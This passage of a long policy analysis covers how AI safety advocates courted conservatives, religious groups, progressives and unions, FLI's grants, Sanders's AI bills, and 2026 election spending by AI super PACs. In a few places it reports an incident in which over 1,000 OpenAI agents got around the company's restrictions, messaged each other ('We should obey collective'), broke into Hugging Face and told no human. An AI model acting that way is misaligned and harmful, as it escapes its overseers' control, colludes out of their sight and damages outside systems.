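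Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025) hosts a similar letter from November 24, against preemption in the defense bill. Its signers include Walter Kim, president of the National Association of Evangelicals, and Mat Staver, founder of the conservative Christian legal group Liberty Counsel. Nearly twenty rabbis also signed, so the letter did not come only from the right. The signers wanted a strong federal framework that would not displace state laws. They mentioned children, sexual images made without consent and unfair treatment of workers, but not extinction. They also said they were not asking Congress to "halt progress".

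### Distrust of Big Tech and elites

Senator Josh Hawley's case against AI, including the statement that Toscano and Stone tested, is about who holds power. Someone can believe that AI serves a rich elite without believing that it could escape human control. A perfectly obedient superintelligence owned by one company would strengthen Hawley's complaint. Both fears can still lead to the same policy, as they do in Hawley's testing bill with Richard Blumenthal.

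Steve Bannon has joined safety groups in opposing preemption and superintelligence. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quotes Ben Cumming, FLI's head of communications, as saying that no other issue has Bannon, Ralph Nader, Glenn Beck and Bernie Sanders "fighting for the same thing". All four had endorsed a declaration of priorities that included "Keeping Humans In Charge" and "Accountability for AI companies". These priorities are broad enough for people with very different aims to support, and the newspaper notes that the new allies do not necessarily share the safety movement's most extreme fears.

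Andreessen uses distrust of big companies to argue against safety advocates. In a 2023 essay, he compared the advocates to the Baptists whose campaign for Prohibition unintentionally enriched bootleggers. Large AI companies are the bootleggers in this comparison, because they can afford to comply with rules that would ruin smaller rivals. David Sacks made a similar charge in October 2025, when he accused Anthropic of using fear to shape regulation for its own benefit.

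Fixed compliance costs favour large companies. A $2 million audit would take 0.02% of the annual revenue of a company with $10 billion in revenue, but 20% for a startup with $10 million. Advocates reply that the frontier AI laws they supported in California, New York and Illinois apply only to large developers, so most startups would be exempt. Microsoft and Meta also wanted the moratorium on state laws, which is hard to explain if such laws protect big companies from competition. The charge that companies back regulation to hold off competitors is more plausible against Anthropic, which sells frontier AI while funding a campaign for rules, though those rules could benefit Anthropic and still be needed.

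### National security and China

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) presents AI testing as a defence against America's enemies. Rocco describes a letter that the group sent to the White House in May 2026. It asked for:

- mandatory tests of whether frontier models could help with cyberattacks or weapons development;
- security reviews that a model must pass before its developer can win federal contracts;
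- a permanent enforcement body in the Commerce Department.

ARI's director, Eric Gastfriend, praised the "safety-forward messaging" of some administration officials, and the group criticised Sacks, who had already left his post, for a "let them cook" approach. This let Republicans support regulation while siding with Trump.

Sacks had warned that regulation would threaten America's position in the race with China. In a 2023 essay, Andreessen went further and called Chinese dominance of AI the greatest risk. If a Chinese company is only a few months behind, even a short delay for testing could end America's lead.

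ARI and the evangelical leaders both accept that the country should compete in AI, but they make different arguments to conservatives. ARI argues that a model which terrorists or foreign governments can exploit makes Americans less safe. The evangelical leaders told Trump "We must win," but said that winning would not justify every sacrifice. They didn't say how large a sacrifice, or how long a delay, they would accept.

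The other answer is to reject the race. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), tells The American Conservative's staff in the magazine's *TAC Right Now* that building machines smarter than any human would probably end humanity. If so, winning the race would be no better than losing it. The main point in dispute is Sacks's assumption that the winner could control what it built.

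ARI's answer is easier for a Republican to accept but less useful to anyone who wants a halt. A senator who has learned to think of AI as a contest with China may support security tests and still vote against a halt, especially without an agreement that would make China stop too.

### Who signed the superintelligence statement, and why

FLI released its call for a prohibition on superintelligence on October 22, 2025. The signatories from the right included Bannon, Beck, Moore and Kim. Obama's adviser Susan Rice also signed, as did Mike Mullen, who chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff under George W. Bush and Obama. According to the Center for AI Safety, more than 50,000 people endorsed the call.

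A varied list of signatories lets news outlets choose the names their readers know. The headline of Reuters' *US right-wing media figures, tech pioneers call for superintelligent AI ban* (2025) leads with people like Bannon and Beck, while Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) leads with Prince Harry. The conservative youth organisation Turning Point USA also covered the statement and described the concerns it lists. These range from lost jobs and civil liberties to human extinction, and someone worried about any one of them could have signed.

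Several signatories gave their reasons for signing in FLI's press release. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, quotes Moore as calling superintelligent machines "unacceptably dangerous and immoral" and "completely unnecessary". Kim warned against racing ahead "without clear and morally informed parameters". Mark Beall, of the AI Policy Network, said that power "without moral restraint" could be the ultimate human hubris and that prudence required listening when researchers warned of extinction.

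They described the policy differently. The computer scientist Stuart Russell said the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures, but the statement calls for a "prohibition". A conservative who agrees with Russell might drop the prohibition once scientists were satisfied with the safety measures, while one who agrees with Moore that superintelligence is immoral might never support building it. The statement also requires strong public support before the prohibition is lifted, which would give such people a reason to keep it.

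Neither Bannon nor Beck responded to Reuters' request for comment, but Beck had talked about superintelligence on his show three months earlier. According to TheBlaze (2025), the media company Beck founded, he told his audience that AI would progress from systems for specific tasks to systems that match people at any intellectual task, and then to superintelligence, "when things get really, really creepy". The record of a House hearing on July 16, 2025 includes the article. Given these remarks, Beck's signature probably reflects concern about superintelligence itself. Bannon's could reflect the same concern, or a wish to stop a few companies from gaining so much power.

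FLI published a poll alongside the statement. In the poll, 64% of Americans said superintelligence should wait until scientists agree it is safe and controllable, and 5% supported the current unregulated development. FLI's president, Max Tegmark, concluded that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". That overstates the result, since people can dislike unregulated development and still want their country to build superintelligence first.

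### The argument over Glenn Beck

In 2023, users of the online forum LessWrong debated whether Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of MIRI and perhaps the best-known advocate of a halt to advanced AI development, should appear on Glenn Beck's program. In the thread, *I think Eliezer should go on Glenn Beck*, advocates weighed support on the right against support on the left.

The person who proposed the appearance argued that Beck took extinction seriously, already cited Yudkowsky, and reached older conservatives who vote and write to Congress. Beck reportedly wanted to interview AI experts such as Geoffrey Hinton, but some had declined for political reasons. No equally prominent liberal host was offering the same opportunity.

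Objectors feared that AI safety would become a conservative cause and lose the support of progressives, who, in one commenter's view, dominate most American institutions. Another commenter thought that no cause could win over both parties. This person argued that AI safety needs government action, so advocates should choose the left and stay away from Beck. A milder suggestion was that experts brief Beck privately without appearing on his show.

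Supporters of the appearance pointed out that liberals rarely watch conservative talk shows and might never notice it. They also argued that avoiding conservative programs while appearing on neutral ones could itself make the issue partisan. One commenter gave suspicion of China as an example of a view both parties share.

None of them had evidence about how much support an appearance would gain or lose, and nobody seems to have tested it since. The experiment in which suspicion of political bias made ChatGPT less persuasive supports the objectors, but only if progressives hear about the appearance and conclude that the speaker is on the other side. Progressives would find it harder to dismiss an advocate as partisan if the advocate also appeared on liberal programs.

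By July 2025 one of the strongest objectors, who had thought an appearance would probably be harmful, had changed their mind. They wrote "I think it's great now" and said they had already made an appearance themselves. The user who asked them about it had suggested that the issue was starting to look anti-Trump. Republicans by then held the White House and both chambers of Congress, so no federal law could have passed without their support.

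Other advocates also went on conservative media. Daniel Kokotajlo told Beck in April 2025 that companies were in a "reckless race" (TheBlaze's *‘Permanent dystopia’* (2025)). Tegmark also appeared on Beck's show, where Beck said that Sam Altman "believes he's creating God" (TheBlaze's *MIT professor's 4 critical steps to stop AI from hijacking humanity*). That remark combines the religious argument with the one about elites. Yudkowsky and Soares made their case on the podcast of a conservative economic policy group, where the host was openly sceptical (American Compass' *Is AI Really Going to Kill Us All?*).

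### Who paid for the outreach

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) reports on its own pages that it has given grants and staff help to conservative and religious groups. Its largest grant to a conservative group was $550,000 to the Institute for Family Studies for a project called "Pro-Family, Pro-Human AI", according to FLI's *Institute for Family Studies* (2026). That page does not mention the January 2026 survey, so it isn't evidence that FLI paid for the survey. FLI's *Faith Matters Foundation* (2026) records $174,000 for Organized Intelligence, a Latter-day Saint initiative on AI.

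Perrigo reports that staff at the Future of Life Institute (FLI) also shared the evangelical leaders' letter with journalists. Moore launched the letter at an event where Tegmark spoke and an FLI employee moderated. FLI's *Perspectives of Traditional Religions on Positive AI Futures* lists that event alongside others at the Vatican and in Salt Lake City.

| Recipient or project | FLI's contribution | Purpose |
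|---|---|---|
| Institute for Family Studies | $550,000 | Guide AI development to protect families |
| Faith Matters Foundation | $174,000 | Latter-day Saint discussion of AI |
| Evangelical leaders' letter | Web page, press contacts and a launch panel | Appeal to Trump |
| The Gospel Coalition, New Polity, Wheaton College and other religious projects | Up to $1.5 million in total | Podcasts, events and training for clergy |
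| AI and Faith, with the Institute for Security and Technology | A grant from a separate $5 million programme | Educational material for religious communities |

Much of this money was not aimed only at conservatives. The Future of Life Institute (FLI)'s *Request for Proposals on religious projects tackling the challenges* shows that Reform Jewish, Muslim and Hindu projects also won grants. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Religious Voices and Responsible AI* describes a pilot with evangelical churches in Southern California and mosques on the West Coast. FLI's *Multistakeholder Engagement for Safe and Prosperous AI* told applicants that FLI welcomed work with particular political groups but was unlikely to fund anything "overly partisan".

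This funding makes it easier for opponents to question the movement's motives. In a 2023 essay, Andreessen dismissed AI safety experts as people whose jobs depend on predicting disaster. Sacks has complained about money from effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good and whose donors have funded much of the work on AI safety. A Republican who suspects that wealthy secular donors in California are buying religious and conservative support can point to real grants.

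The grant rules provide a partial answer. FLI publishes its grants, and it barred the religious groups from spending theirs on lobbying or candidates. But it also required applicants to name "red lines" that AI developers must not cross. Applicants chose the red lines themselves, though FLI offered the evangelical letter's sentence about uncontrollable machines as an example and suggested that applicants address the power of an "unrepresentative secular elite". FLI was therefore paying for more than neutral education, although groups that disagreed did not have to apply.

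Sacks has also accused Anthropic of using Democratic states to bring in "woke" AI rules indirectly. Some state AI laws do concern racial or sexual bias, but California's frontier law is about safety. The conservative texts discussed here also say little about bias, and Hawley and Staver are unlikely to be promoting progressive politics. These points are a stronger defense of frontier safety laws than of all the bills that advocates sometimes support as part of a coalition.

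### What the campaigns can take credit for

The clearest results are those the organisations took part in themselves. FLI recruited conservative signatories for its statement. According to a notice linked from Hardin's press release, Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, directed state agencies in March 2026 to work with FLI on training for crisis counsellors and a form for reporting harm from AI companions. DeSantis may have needed little persuading, since he had proposed his AI "bill of rights" three months earlier. The project also deals with chatbots' effects on families, not with superintelligence.

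Opposition to preemption is harder to credit to outreach. Faith leaders wrote to Congress in June 2025, and the Senate removed the moratorium on July 1, but many Republican governors and state attorneys general had also objected. The signers of the November faith letter included Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies and leaders of Faith Matters and Organized Intelligence, all groups funded by the Future of Life Institute (FLI). FLI's *2025 Grants* lists the grant to Toscano's institute but gives no month. His institute was already using polls to argue against the moratorium in June 2025, so the grant may have followed its position or helped it campaign.

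Individual conservatives' views often have origins that predate these campaigns. Pope Leo said soon after his election in May 2025 that AI was one reason he chose his name. Four months later, researchers including Tegmark appealed to him to support a ban on superintelligence. FLI had sent people to a Vatican forum in 2024, but the Vatican already had its own AI advisers.

Beck's interest goes back further. In an old LessWrong thread, *Glenn Beck discusses the Singularity, cites SI*, users marvel that Beck knew of Yudkowsky and his colleagues at the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was called until 2013, a year before FLI was founded. Recent interviews may have given Beck better arguments and more experts to draw on, but they did not make him a critic.

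Hawley's bill with Blumenthal is the conservative action closest to what safety advocates want, because it would require the government to examine the risk of losing control of AI. Advocates can reasonably claim to have developed many of its ideas, but it is unknown whether Hawley would have sponsored it without them.

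## Campaigns aimed at progressives

Progressives needed less persuading than conservatives that the government should regulate AI. But some of the left's best-known critics of the industry thought that talk of extinction helped AI companies, so safety advocates faced opposition from people who also wanted strict rules. The arguments that later gained support on the left were about who owns AI, whose jobs it takes and who pays for its electricity.

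### The distraction argument

In March 2023, three days after the Future of Life Institute (FLI) published its letter calling for a six-month pause, four researchers who had written an earlier paper on the dangers of language models replied to it. Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023), in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, objected on roughly these grounds:

- AI companies already do harm. They exploit workers, take people's data to build their products, fill the world with synthetic media and concentrate power in a few hands.
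- Talk of "powerful digital minds" exaggerates what the software can do. People then trust its output too much, and blame the machine when they should blame its builders.
- An imagined apocalypse takes attention away from people whom AI systems are already hurting.

The four blamed these priorities on longtermism, a philosophy that gives great weight to the far future. They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks to identify synthetic media. They also wanted companies to disclose their training data and be held accountable for what their products do, and wanted gig workers, artists and immigrants under surveillance to have a say.

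Alex Hanna and Emily Bender went further in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, accusing AI companies of using pseudoscientific reports to "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios". According to Horgan's *An AI Critic Talks to a Tech School*, their book *The AI Con* makes the related claim that warnings of doom work as advertising, because a machine that might kill everyone must be extraordinarily powerful, and that they encourage the public to trust the people who build it. David Sacks made a similar accusation against Anthropic from the right, but he wanted less regulation, while Hanna and Bender want more.

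Part of this argument depends on AI being much weaker than its makers claim. Hanna and Bender compared language models to enormous Magic 8 Balls, toys that give stock answers to any question. In January 2026, Bender was still more concerned about immediate risks, according to Tech Policy Lab's *Science fiction AI is nowhere near reality* (2026). Six months later, OpenAI's agents hacked into Hugging Face, which is hard to reconcile with the Magic 8 Ball comparison. But the complaints about workers, data and power do not depend on AI being weak, and more capable systems could make all of those problems worse.

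*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) reviews the evidence that talk of extinction crowds out other concerns and finds the claim "largely unsupported". Google searches suggest that interest in AI ethics grew or held steady, and organisations in the field kept their funding. This evidence is fairly weak, since interest and funding might have grown faster without the competition. In more convincing experiments by Hoes and Gilardi with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, reading about existential risk made participants more concerned about catastrophe and no less concerned about immediate harms. The experiments are good evidence against the distraction argument as a claim about public opinion, but they don't show how regulators and donors divide their limited time and money.

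### Rules that serve both concerns

The Center for AI Safety, which organised the 2023 extinction statement, replied that the two groups should want many of the same laws. Center for AI Safety's *Existing Policy Proposals Targeting Present and Future Harms* picks out three ideas that were already in circulation. Two came from the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, and one from the European Union's draft AI Act:

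- **Legal liability** would help people whom biased or false output has harmed. It would also give developers a financial reason to prevent more serious failures.
- **Scrutiny during development** could reduce bias in training data and protect copyright. The Center also hopes it would produce fewer systems with the wrong goals and slow the growth of AI capabilities.
- **Human oversight** would let a person overrule a biased decision or switch off a hazardous system.

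The first two serve both purposes fairly well. Human oversight is more doubtful. A person can overrule software that judges loan applications, but the existential-risk argument is about systems that might deceive or resist the people overseeing them.

Bristow and colleagues call the division between ethics and safety a "false binary", but they identify real differences between the two groups of researchers. Safety researchers generally expect that people will eventually be able to build agents that nobody can control, while ethics researchers consider this very unlikely or impossible in the foreseeable future. Safety researchers also tend to want to protect as many people as possible, including future generations, while ethics researchers prioritize people who are already disadvantaged. Some critics charge that rich and mostly white male researchers worry about extinction because it is the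 one AI harm likely to reach them.

These differences limit which policies the alliance can agree on. Someone who thinks loss of control is almost impossible can support liability and audits, but has little reason to support halting the development of superintelligence unless they object to the power it would give its owners.

The split between AI safety and AI ethics researchers has lasted. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) finds that the two communities still work separately, and attributes this partly to the distraction argument and partly to doubts about whether the ethics side's recommendations are practical. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) proposes a broader idea of safety that includes everyday failures of current systems, because people who reject predictions of extinction may otherwise resist safety measures too. This worry is plausible,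 but the paper reviews technical research and does not test how people react.

### Sanders on data centers and ownership

Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, has done more than any other progressive politician to combine these concerns. His *Guardian* article *AI poses unprecedented threats. Congress must act now*, published while Trump was planning an order against state AI laws, set out questions that Congress should answer. The first was who should control AI. The next questions covered jobs, democracy, friendship, the environment and war, and the last was whether AI threatened human control of the planet. The article's figure of nearly 100 million American jobs at risk within a decade came from a report that Sanders had released himself.

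In March 2026, Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York proposed an immediate national moratorium on AI data centers. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, says construction could resume only after Congress passed safeguards ensuring that AI is safe, that workers share in its gains, and that it does not raise electricity prices or damage communities or the environment. According to Gizmodo, the conditions include government review and approval of AI systems before release.

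The bill therefore attaches one of the safety movement's main demands to a popular local cause. It could also slow frontier AI directly, since developers need more and more computing power to train their largest models. But developers could still use the data centers they already have, or build in other countries. The bill tries to limit building abroad by banning exports of AI computing equipment to countries without similar safeguards.

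Ocasio-Cortez began her case for the bill with rising electricity costs, sexual deepfakes and immigration agents' use of AI for surveillance. She then called for a framework to address "the existential harm AI poses to our society". Her examples were all harms that had already happened, though a safety advocate might read "existential harm" as a warning about extinction.

Sanders's next bill, announced on June 18, would give the public part ownership of the largest AI companies through a one-time tax that takes 50% of their stock and puts it in a public fund (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*). The tax would apply to any company that reached $200 million in annual AI sales, according to Newsday (2026). Companies with other businesses, such as online retail, would have to split off their AI operations so that the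 public's half included only those operations.

Sanders justifies the tax by arguing that AI companies built their products from humanity's collective knowledge. He estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion at current valuations and could pay out 5% a year. That is $350 billion, or a little over $1,000 for each of about 340 million Americans. Sanders says that if share prices fell, the companies, not the government, would bear the losses. The government would have paid nothing for its shares, but the annual payments would shrink.

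A seven-member commission would vote the public's shares and could use them to block harmful decisions. In principle, it could stop a company from releasing a dangerous model. The president would nominate the members from a bipartisan list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them.

One objection to the fund is that it would give the public a financial interest in rapid AI growth. Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan* argues that the fund's managers would promote chip sales as eagerly as private investors do, giving companies more influence over the government. It cites Norway's fund, whose large stakes in oil companies do not seem to have made those companies greener. Safety rules would face the same problem, because a pause in frontier development would probably lower the value of AI companies, and every voter would see a smaller payment.

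Public ownership also deals with only one of Sanders's fears. It could stop billionaires from deciding how to use AI, but it wouldn't help if a system escaped human control.

### Sanders on loss of control

In September 2026, Sanders opened *Pause AI Development NOW* with the larger fear, quoting messages that OpenAI's agents had sent one another before the Hugging Face break-in, including "We should obey collective" (Sanders, 2026). He pointed out that over 1,000 agents had got around the company's restrictions and none had told a human. A month earlier, Engagious had found that an account of the same incident persuaded both liberals and conservatives.

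Sanders announced a bill the same day with Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus. According to Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, it would:

- permanently ban the development and use of superintelligence;
- pause other advanced AI until a new federal agency had written safety rules;
- commit the United States to seeking international agreements against superintelligence;
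- punish violators with up to 20 years in prison and companies with a "corporate death penalty".

Developers would then need federal approval before deploying advanced systems, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026).

The ban may be broader than it sounds. According to Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* covers any system that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that developers could easily modify to do so. It also covers systems that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. A strict regulator might apply the first test to products that companies already sell, which would start a fight over existing technology.

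Some current staff at leading AI companies endorsed the bill. Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind speaking personally, told the Associated Press that the current path would most likely end in "an existential catastrophe for humanity". Their support helps Sanders answer the charge that he misunderstands the technology. It would probably not impress Gebru and colleagues, who had complained about the influence of people financially dependent on Silicon Valley.

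Sanders answered the objection that China would carry on without the United States by pointing out that Ronald Reagan had negotiated a nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev. Around the same time, he attended a conference on AI alongside Steve Bannon. But he still used the language of the left. The September announcement also attacked "Big Tech oligarchs", so a progressive could support the bill out of anger at billionaires without accepting the warning about loss of control.

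Cappelletti thought the bill had little chance in a Republican Congress. Democrats who may run for president in 2028 also preferred milder measures. That month Governor Wes Moore of Maryland published a plan to regulate AI, and Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed an order to speed up independent oversight of AI companies.

In a December speech to the Senate, Sanders called AI a "national emergency" and again combined the issues. He spoke about jobs, privacy and children's emotional wellbeing, but also said he was "increasingly terrified" of AI becoming smarter than people (Giella, 2026, *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*). He compared AI companies with restaurants, which states shut down when the food makes customers ill. Sanders was asking listeners to apply an ordinary idea of product safety, even if they had never thought about superintelligence.

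### Unions

Most unions took up AI because of its effects on their members. In 2025 the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, and 29 national unions asked senators to remove the ban on state AI laws from Trump's budget bill. The AFL-CIO's *Unions Urge Senators to Remove Ban on State-Level AI Accountability Laws* describes a danger to workers' "rights, jobs and safety". In April 2026 the federation's president, Liz Shuler, called AI the "single biggest threat to working people of our lifetime", according to Broadband Breakfast's *AFL-CIO President Calls AI 'Single Biggest Threat to Working People'*.

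Unions sometimes use the safety movement's vocabulary to mean something else. In a statement about a press conference in California, the AFL-CIO referred to "the existential risks that AI poses to workers", meaning lost or worse jobs, unsafe workplaces and invasions of privacy. An advocate would be wrong to count this as support for rules on human extinction.

Safety organisations have sometimes supported unions on the unions' own concerns about AI. In May 2026 the Economic Policy Institute, a research group close to the labor movement, helped lead 40 organisations in a letter asking Congress to put workers at the center of federal AI law. The Economic Policy Institute's *40 Organizations* (2026) lists the AFL-CIO, the American Federation of Teachers (AFT) and unions of public employees and communications workers among the signers. FLI and Oxfam America added their names after the coalition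 had delivered the letter, according to the institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026). The letter begins with employers' use of AI, discrimination and threats to workers' rights, a different cause from the prohibition on superintelligence that FLI wants.

The AFT's president, Randi Weingarten, has moved closest to the safety movement. In September she said that warnings of rogue AI agents extinguishing humanity were "no longer the stuff of science fiction", according to VitalLaw's *AFT president says ‘AI safety must be the priority’*. On December 1, in *We Must Keep Humans in Control*, Weingarten (2026) called for an immediate pause on frontier systems that pose "potentially catastrophic or existential risks" until enforceable and independently verified safeguards were in place. She also demanded a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems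 modify and improve themselves. The safety movement makes these demands in the same terms, but Weingarten also complained that the race for more powerful AI neglects workers' economic security.

Her position has drawn criticism from further left. The World Socialist Web Site's *AFT President Weingarten’s AI “safety standard” is a corporatist pact with Microsoft* (2026) objects that the union signed its AI safety standard with Microsoft, which funds the union's AI academy, and that Weingarten shared a platform with Bannon. The Microsoft money is a fair reason to examine the standard, but a weaker reason to doubt the call for a pause, which would restrict the industry far more. The objection to Bannon shows that an alliance across parties can lose advocates support on the left, as participants in the argument over Glenn Beck had feared.

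Other unions have good reasons to support the industry. *Labor unions nationwide are navigating the explosive growth of AI* (Hsu and Martin, 2026) reports that building trades unions are already benefiting from data center construction. *The Labor Movement Is Divided Over How to Deal With AI* (Arria, 2026) describes union leaders who have embraced AI and met resistance from their own members. As recently as December 7, *Why Isn't American Labor Leading the Fight Against AI?* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) concluded that many unions see reasons to back AI companies despite the predictions of job losses.

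Unions can put pressure on Democrats in ways that safety organisations cannot. At a union convention in June 2026, delegates told elected leaders that they could stand with Big Tech or with working people but not both, according to Axios' *Unions prepare for battle over AI in 2028 elections* (2026). *New Data Shows High Trust In Unions On AI, AFL-CIO Says* (Ryan, 2026) reports that workers trust unions more than either party to push for AI policies that protect them. The AFL-CIO supplied that finding and benefits from it, but the finding is consistent with independent polls that show distrust of both parties.

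The AFT also helps fund Guardrails Alliance, which spent money opposing candidates in the 2026 elections. Another group on the populist left, Who Decides, organises people but does not spend on candidates, according to Gage. Weingarten and Sanders share this faction's complaint about who controls AI, but add that nobody may be able to control the most powerful systems.

### "Other priorities"

The distraction argument came from researchers, but many members of the public had a similar reaction to the 2023 extinction statement. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, had found that 59% of Americans agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed. It then asked a new sample to explain their answers, and 31.2% of that sample disagreed. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* sorts their reasons by theme:

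| Reason for disagreeing | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other priorities matter more | 36% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
| People will keep AI under control | 8.8% |
| AI brings benefits | 8.8% |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% |

Climate change was an especially common example of a problem people considered more important, with one person citing "earth literally being on fire." Among those who disagreed, 43.3% of younger people mentioned other priorities, compared with 27.8% of older people. Young Americans lean left, so this fits the idea that AI risk competes with progressive causes, but age is a poor substitute for party or ideology.

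The finding also covers only about 11% of everyone surveyed (36% of the 31.2% who disagreed). The statement invited comparisons by placing AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. A person could reject that ranking and still want strict rules for AI, as Rethink Priorities acknowledges.

These answers are now dated. Several people said that AI was too primitive to worry about, and one complained that Siri could not reliably take down a text message. The Hugging Face incident has made that position much harder to hold. Climate change has also become a reason to oppose the AI industry, so someone who dismissed AI risk in 2023 because the climate mattered more might now be campaigning against a data center. In an AP-NORC poll that Cappelletti cites, 53% of Americans were extremely or very concerned about AI's environmental impact, up from 41% a year earlier, and Democrats accounted for much of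 the increase.

### From electricity bills to catastrophic risk

Campaigners who lead with jobs and data centers hope that people drawn in by those issues will go on to support rules against catastrophe. Others fear that the local issues will replace the larger one.

The case for starting with concrete harms is strong if the goal is to get people to act. In March 2026 the Social Change Lab, a British research group, published a randomised trial in which 3,467 British adults read about different harms from AI. On an index of willingness to act, environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58 and human extinction 14. Over a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation. Extinction also came last in the Seismic Foundation's American message test, although jobs came first there. But the British result is not specific to progressives, and people who signed a petition for AI regulation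 in general may not want tests of frontier models.

Hoes and Gilardi's experiments are only slightly reassuring for campaigners, who need to know whether months of talking about electricity bills make people more or less interested in the risk of losing control of AI. The experiments tested the reverse. No published study appears to have followed progressives for long enough to find out.

There is only partial evidence on whether campaigning on concrete issues leads progressive leaders to worry about catastrophe or replaces that worry. Sanders campaigned on data centers and ownership for months and then proposed the strictest superintelligence bill in Congress, so these issues did not replace his concern about catastrophe. But they did not lead him to it, because he had already raised the danger of losing control in his *Guardian* article, before any of the three bills. Weingarten is a better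 example of someone whose work begins with concrete issues, in her case jobs and schools. However, she gave her warnings after the Hugging Face incident, which may have persuaded her regardless of her earlier campaigning.

Replacement is a greater danger in negotiations over laws than in people's minds. A company can pay for its own electricity, hire union electricians and move a data center away from houses. Those concessions might satisfy most of its local opponents without making its frontier models any safer. The moratorium bill guards against this by requiring approval of AI systems before construction can resume. But Congress would bargain over each condition separately, and protection from higher electricity bills is the easiest to grant. By September 2026 the House had passed a bill on who pays for data centers' power, while no bill requiring safety tests had reached a floor vote.

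## The 2026 elections as a test

Groups on several sides of the AI debate spent tens of millions of dollars on the congressional elections of November 3, 2026. Some hoped to show politicians that supporting AI rules is safe for them, or that taking AI-industry money is dangerous. The results seem to support these claims, but voters across the country were turning against Republicans, and that alone would have produced most of the same results.

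### The spenders

Leading the Future wants light rules and a single federal standard that overrides state laws. Fortune (2025) reported that the group launched with $100 million and planned to support friendly politicians in both parties. By the eve of the election, it had received $125 million from OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, Anna Brockman, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and its founders, according to *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026).

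Public First formed in response and wants stronger safeguards. Its nonprofit, Public First Action, had raised more than $80 million by the end of June (Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026)). Anthropic gave the nonprofit $40 million in two donations, but Anthropic (2026) says the money is for public education and policy work and cannot be used to influence any candidate's election. The $40 million therefore should not count as campaign spending, although it may have freed other donors' money for candidates. According to Koltai's figures, about $24 million went from the nonprofit to the network's super PACs.

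The other two groups mainly attack candidates. Guardrails Alliance started in June with about $5 million from tech workers, unions and parents, and did not try to match the industry's spending (The Next Web, *A $5M tech-worker PAC is taking on Big Tech’s $100M war chest*, 2026). It wants to make AI-industry money a liability for any politician who benefits from it, and it opposed candidates of both parties (Curi, *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates*, 2026). Tomorrow Together, which a veteran of Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign helps lead, has a similar aim but targeted only Republicans. It launched in September and spent $4 million against four vulnerable House members, according to Raw Story's *Democrats target four Republicans over 'nitroglycerin' issue that 'voters hate'* (2026). It then bought $2.5 million of ads against Senators Jon Husted of Ohio and Roger Marshall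 of Kansas (Gold, *Democratic pro-AI regulation PAC spends against Senate Republicans*, 2026).

Two trackers give different totals for spending by AI-focused super PACs. The one Gage uses, run by the publication Transformer, showed $72.3 million on November 6. Of that, $27.9 million came from the side that wants light rules and $44.4 million from the groups that want stronger ones. *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (White, 2026) put the total at $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats by November 3.

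The two trackers probably count different committees. Both use filings with the Federal Election Commission, and the lower total is the later one, so timing cannot explain the difference. Transformer's *About This Tracker* describes a hand-picked list of PACs with known ties to the industry. White includes Alliance for a Better Future, a pro-AI group that supports Republicans. Gage takes that group's spending from White, which suggests that Transformer leaves it out. But the group spent only about $2 million in the races White describes, so most of the gap remains unexplained.

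Both totals also leave out a lot of money. Build American AI, a nonprofit tied to Leading the Future, had about $50 million in August and planned to run ads in several battleground states defending data centers (Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026)). On the other side, Democratic-aligned campaigns and outside groups spent $140 million on ads against data centers, according to Newsweek. That is nearly twice what all the AI super PACs spent, and many of the super PACs' ads were not about AI.

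### One arm for each party

Leading the Future and Public First each ran one super PAC for Democrats and another for Republicans. Leading the Future gave about $20 million each to its Democratic super PAC, Think Big, and its Republican one, American Mission. Public First's Democratic super PAC is Jobs and Democracy, led by Brad Carson, and its Republican one is Defending Our Values, led by the former Republican congressman Chris Stewart.

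Each network needs votes from both parties in Congress, and neither could know in advance which party would control it. Leading the Future copied the structure from Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC network, and the two share a strategist, according to a tracker run by the newsletter Citation Needed.

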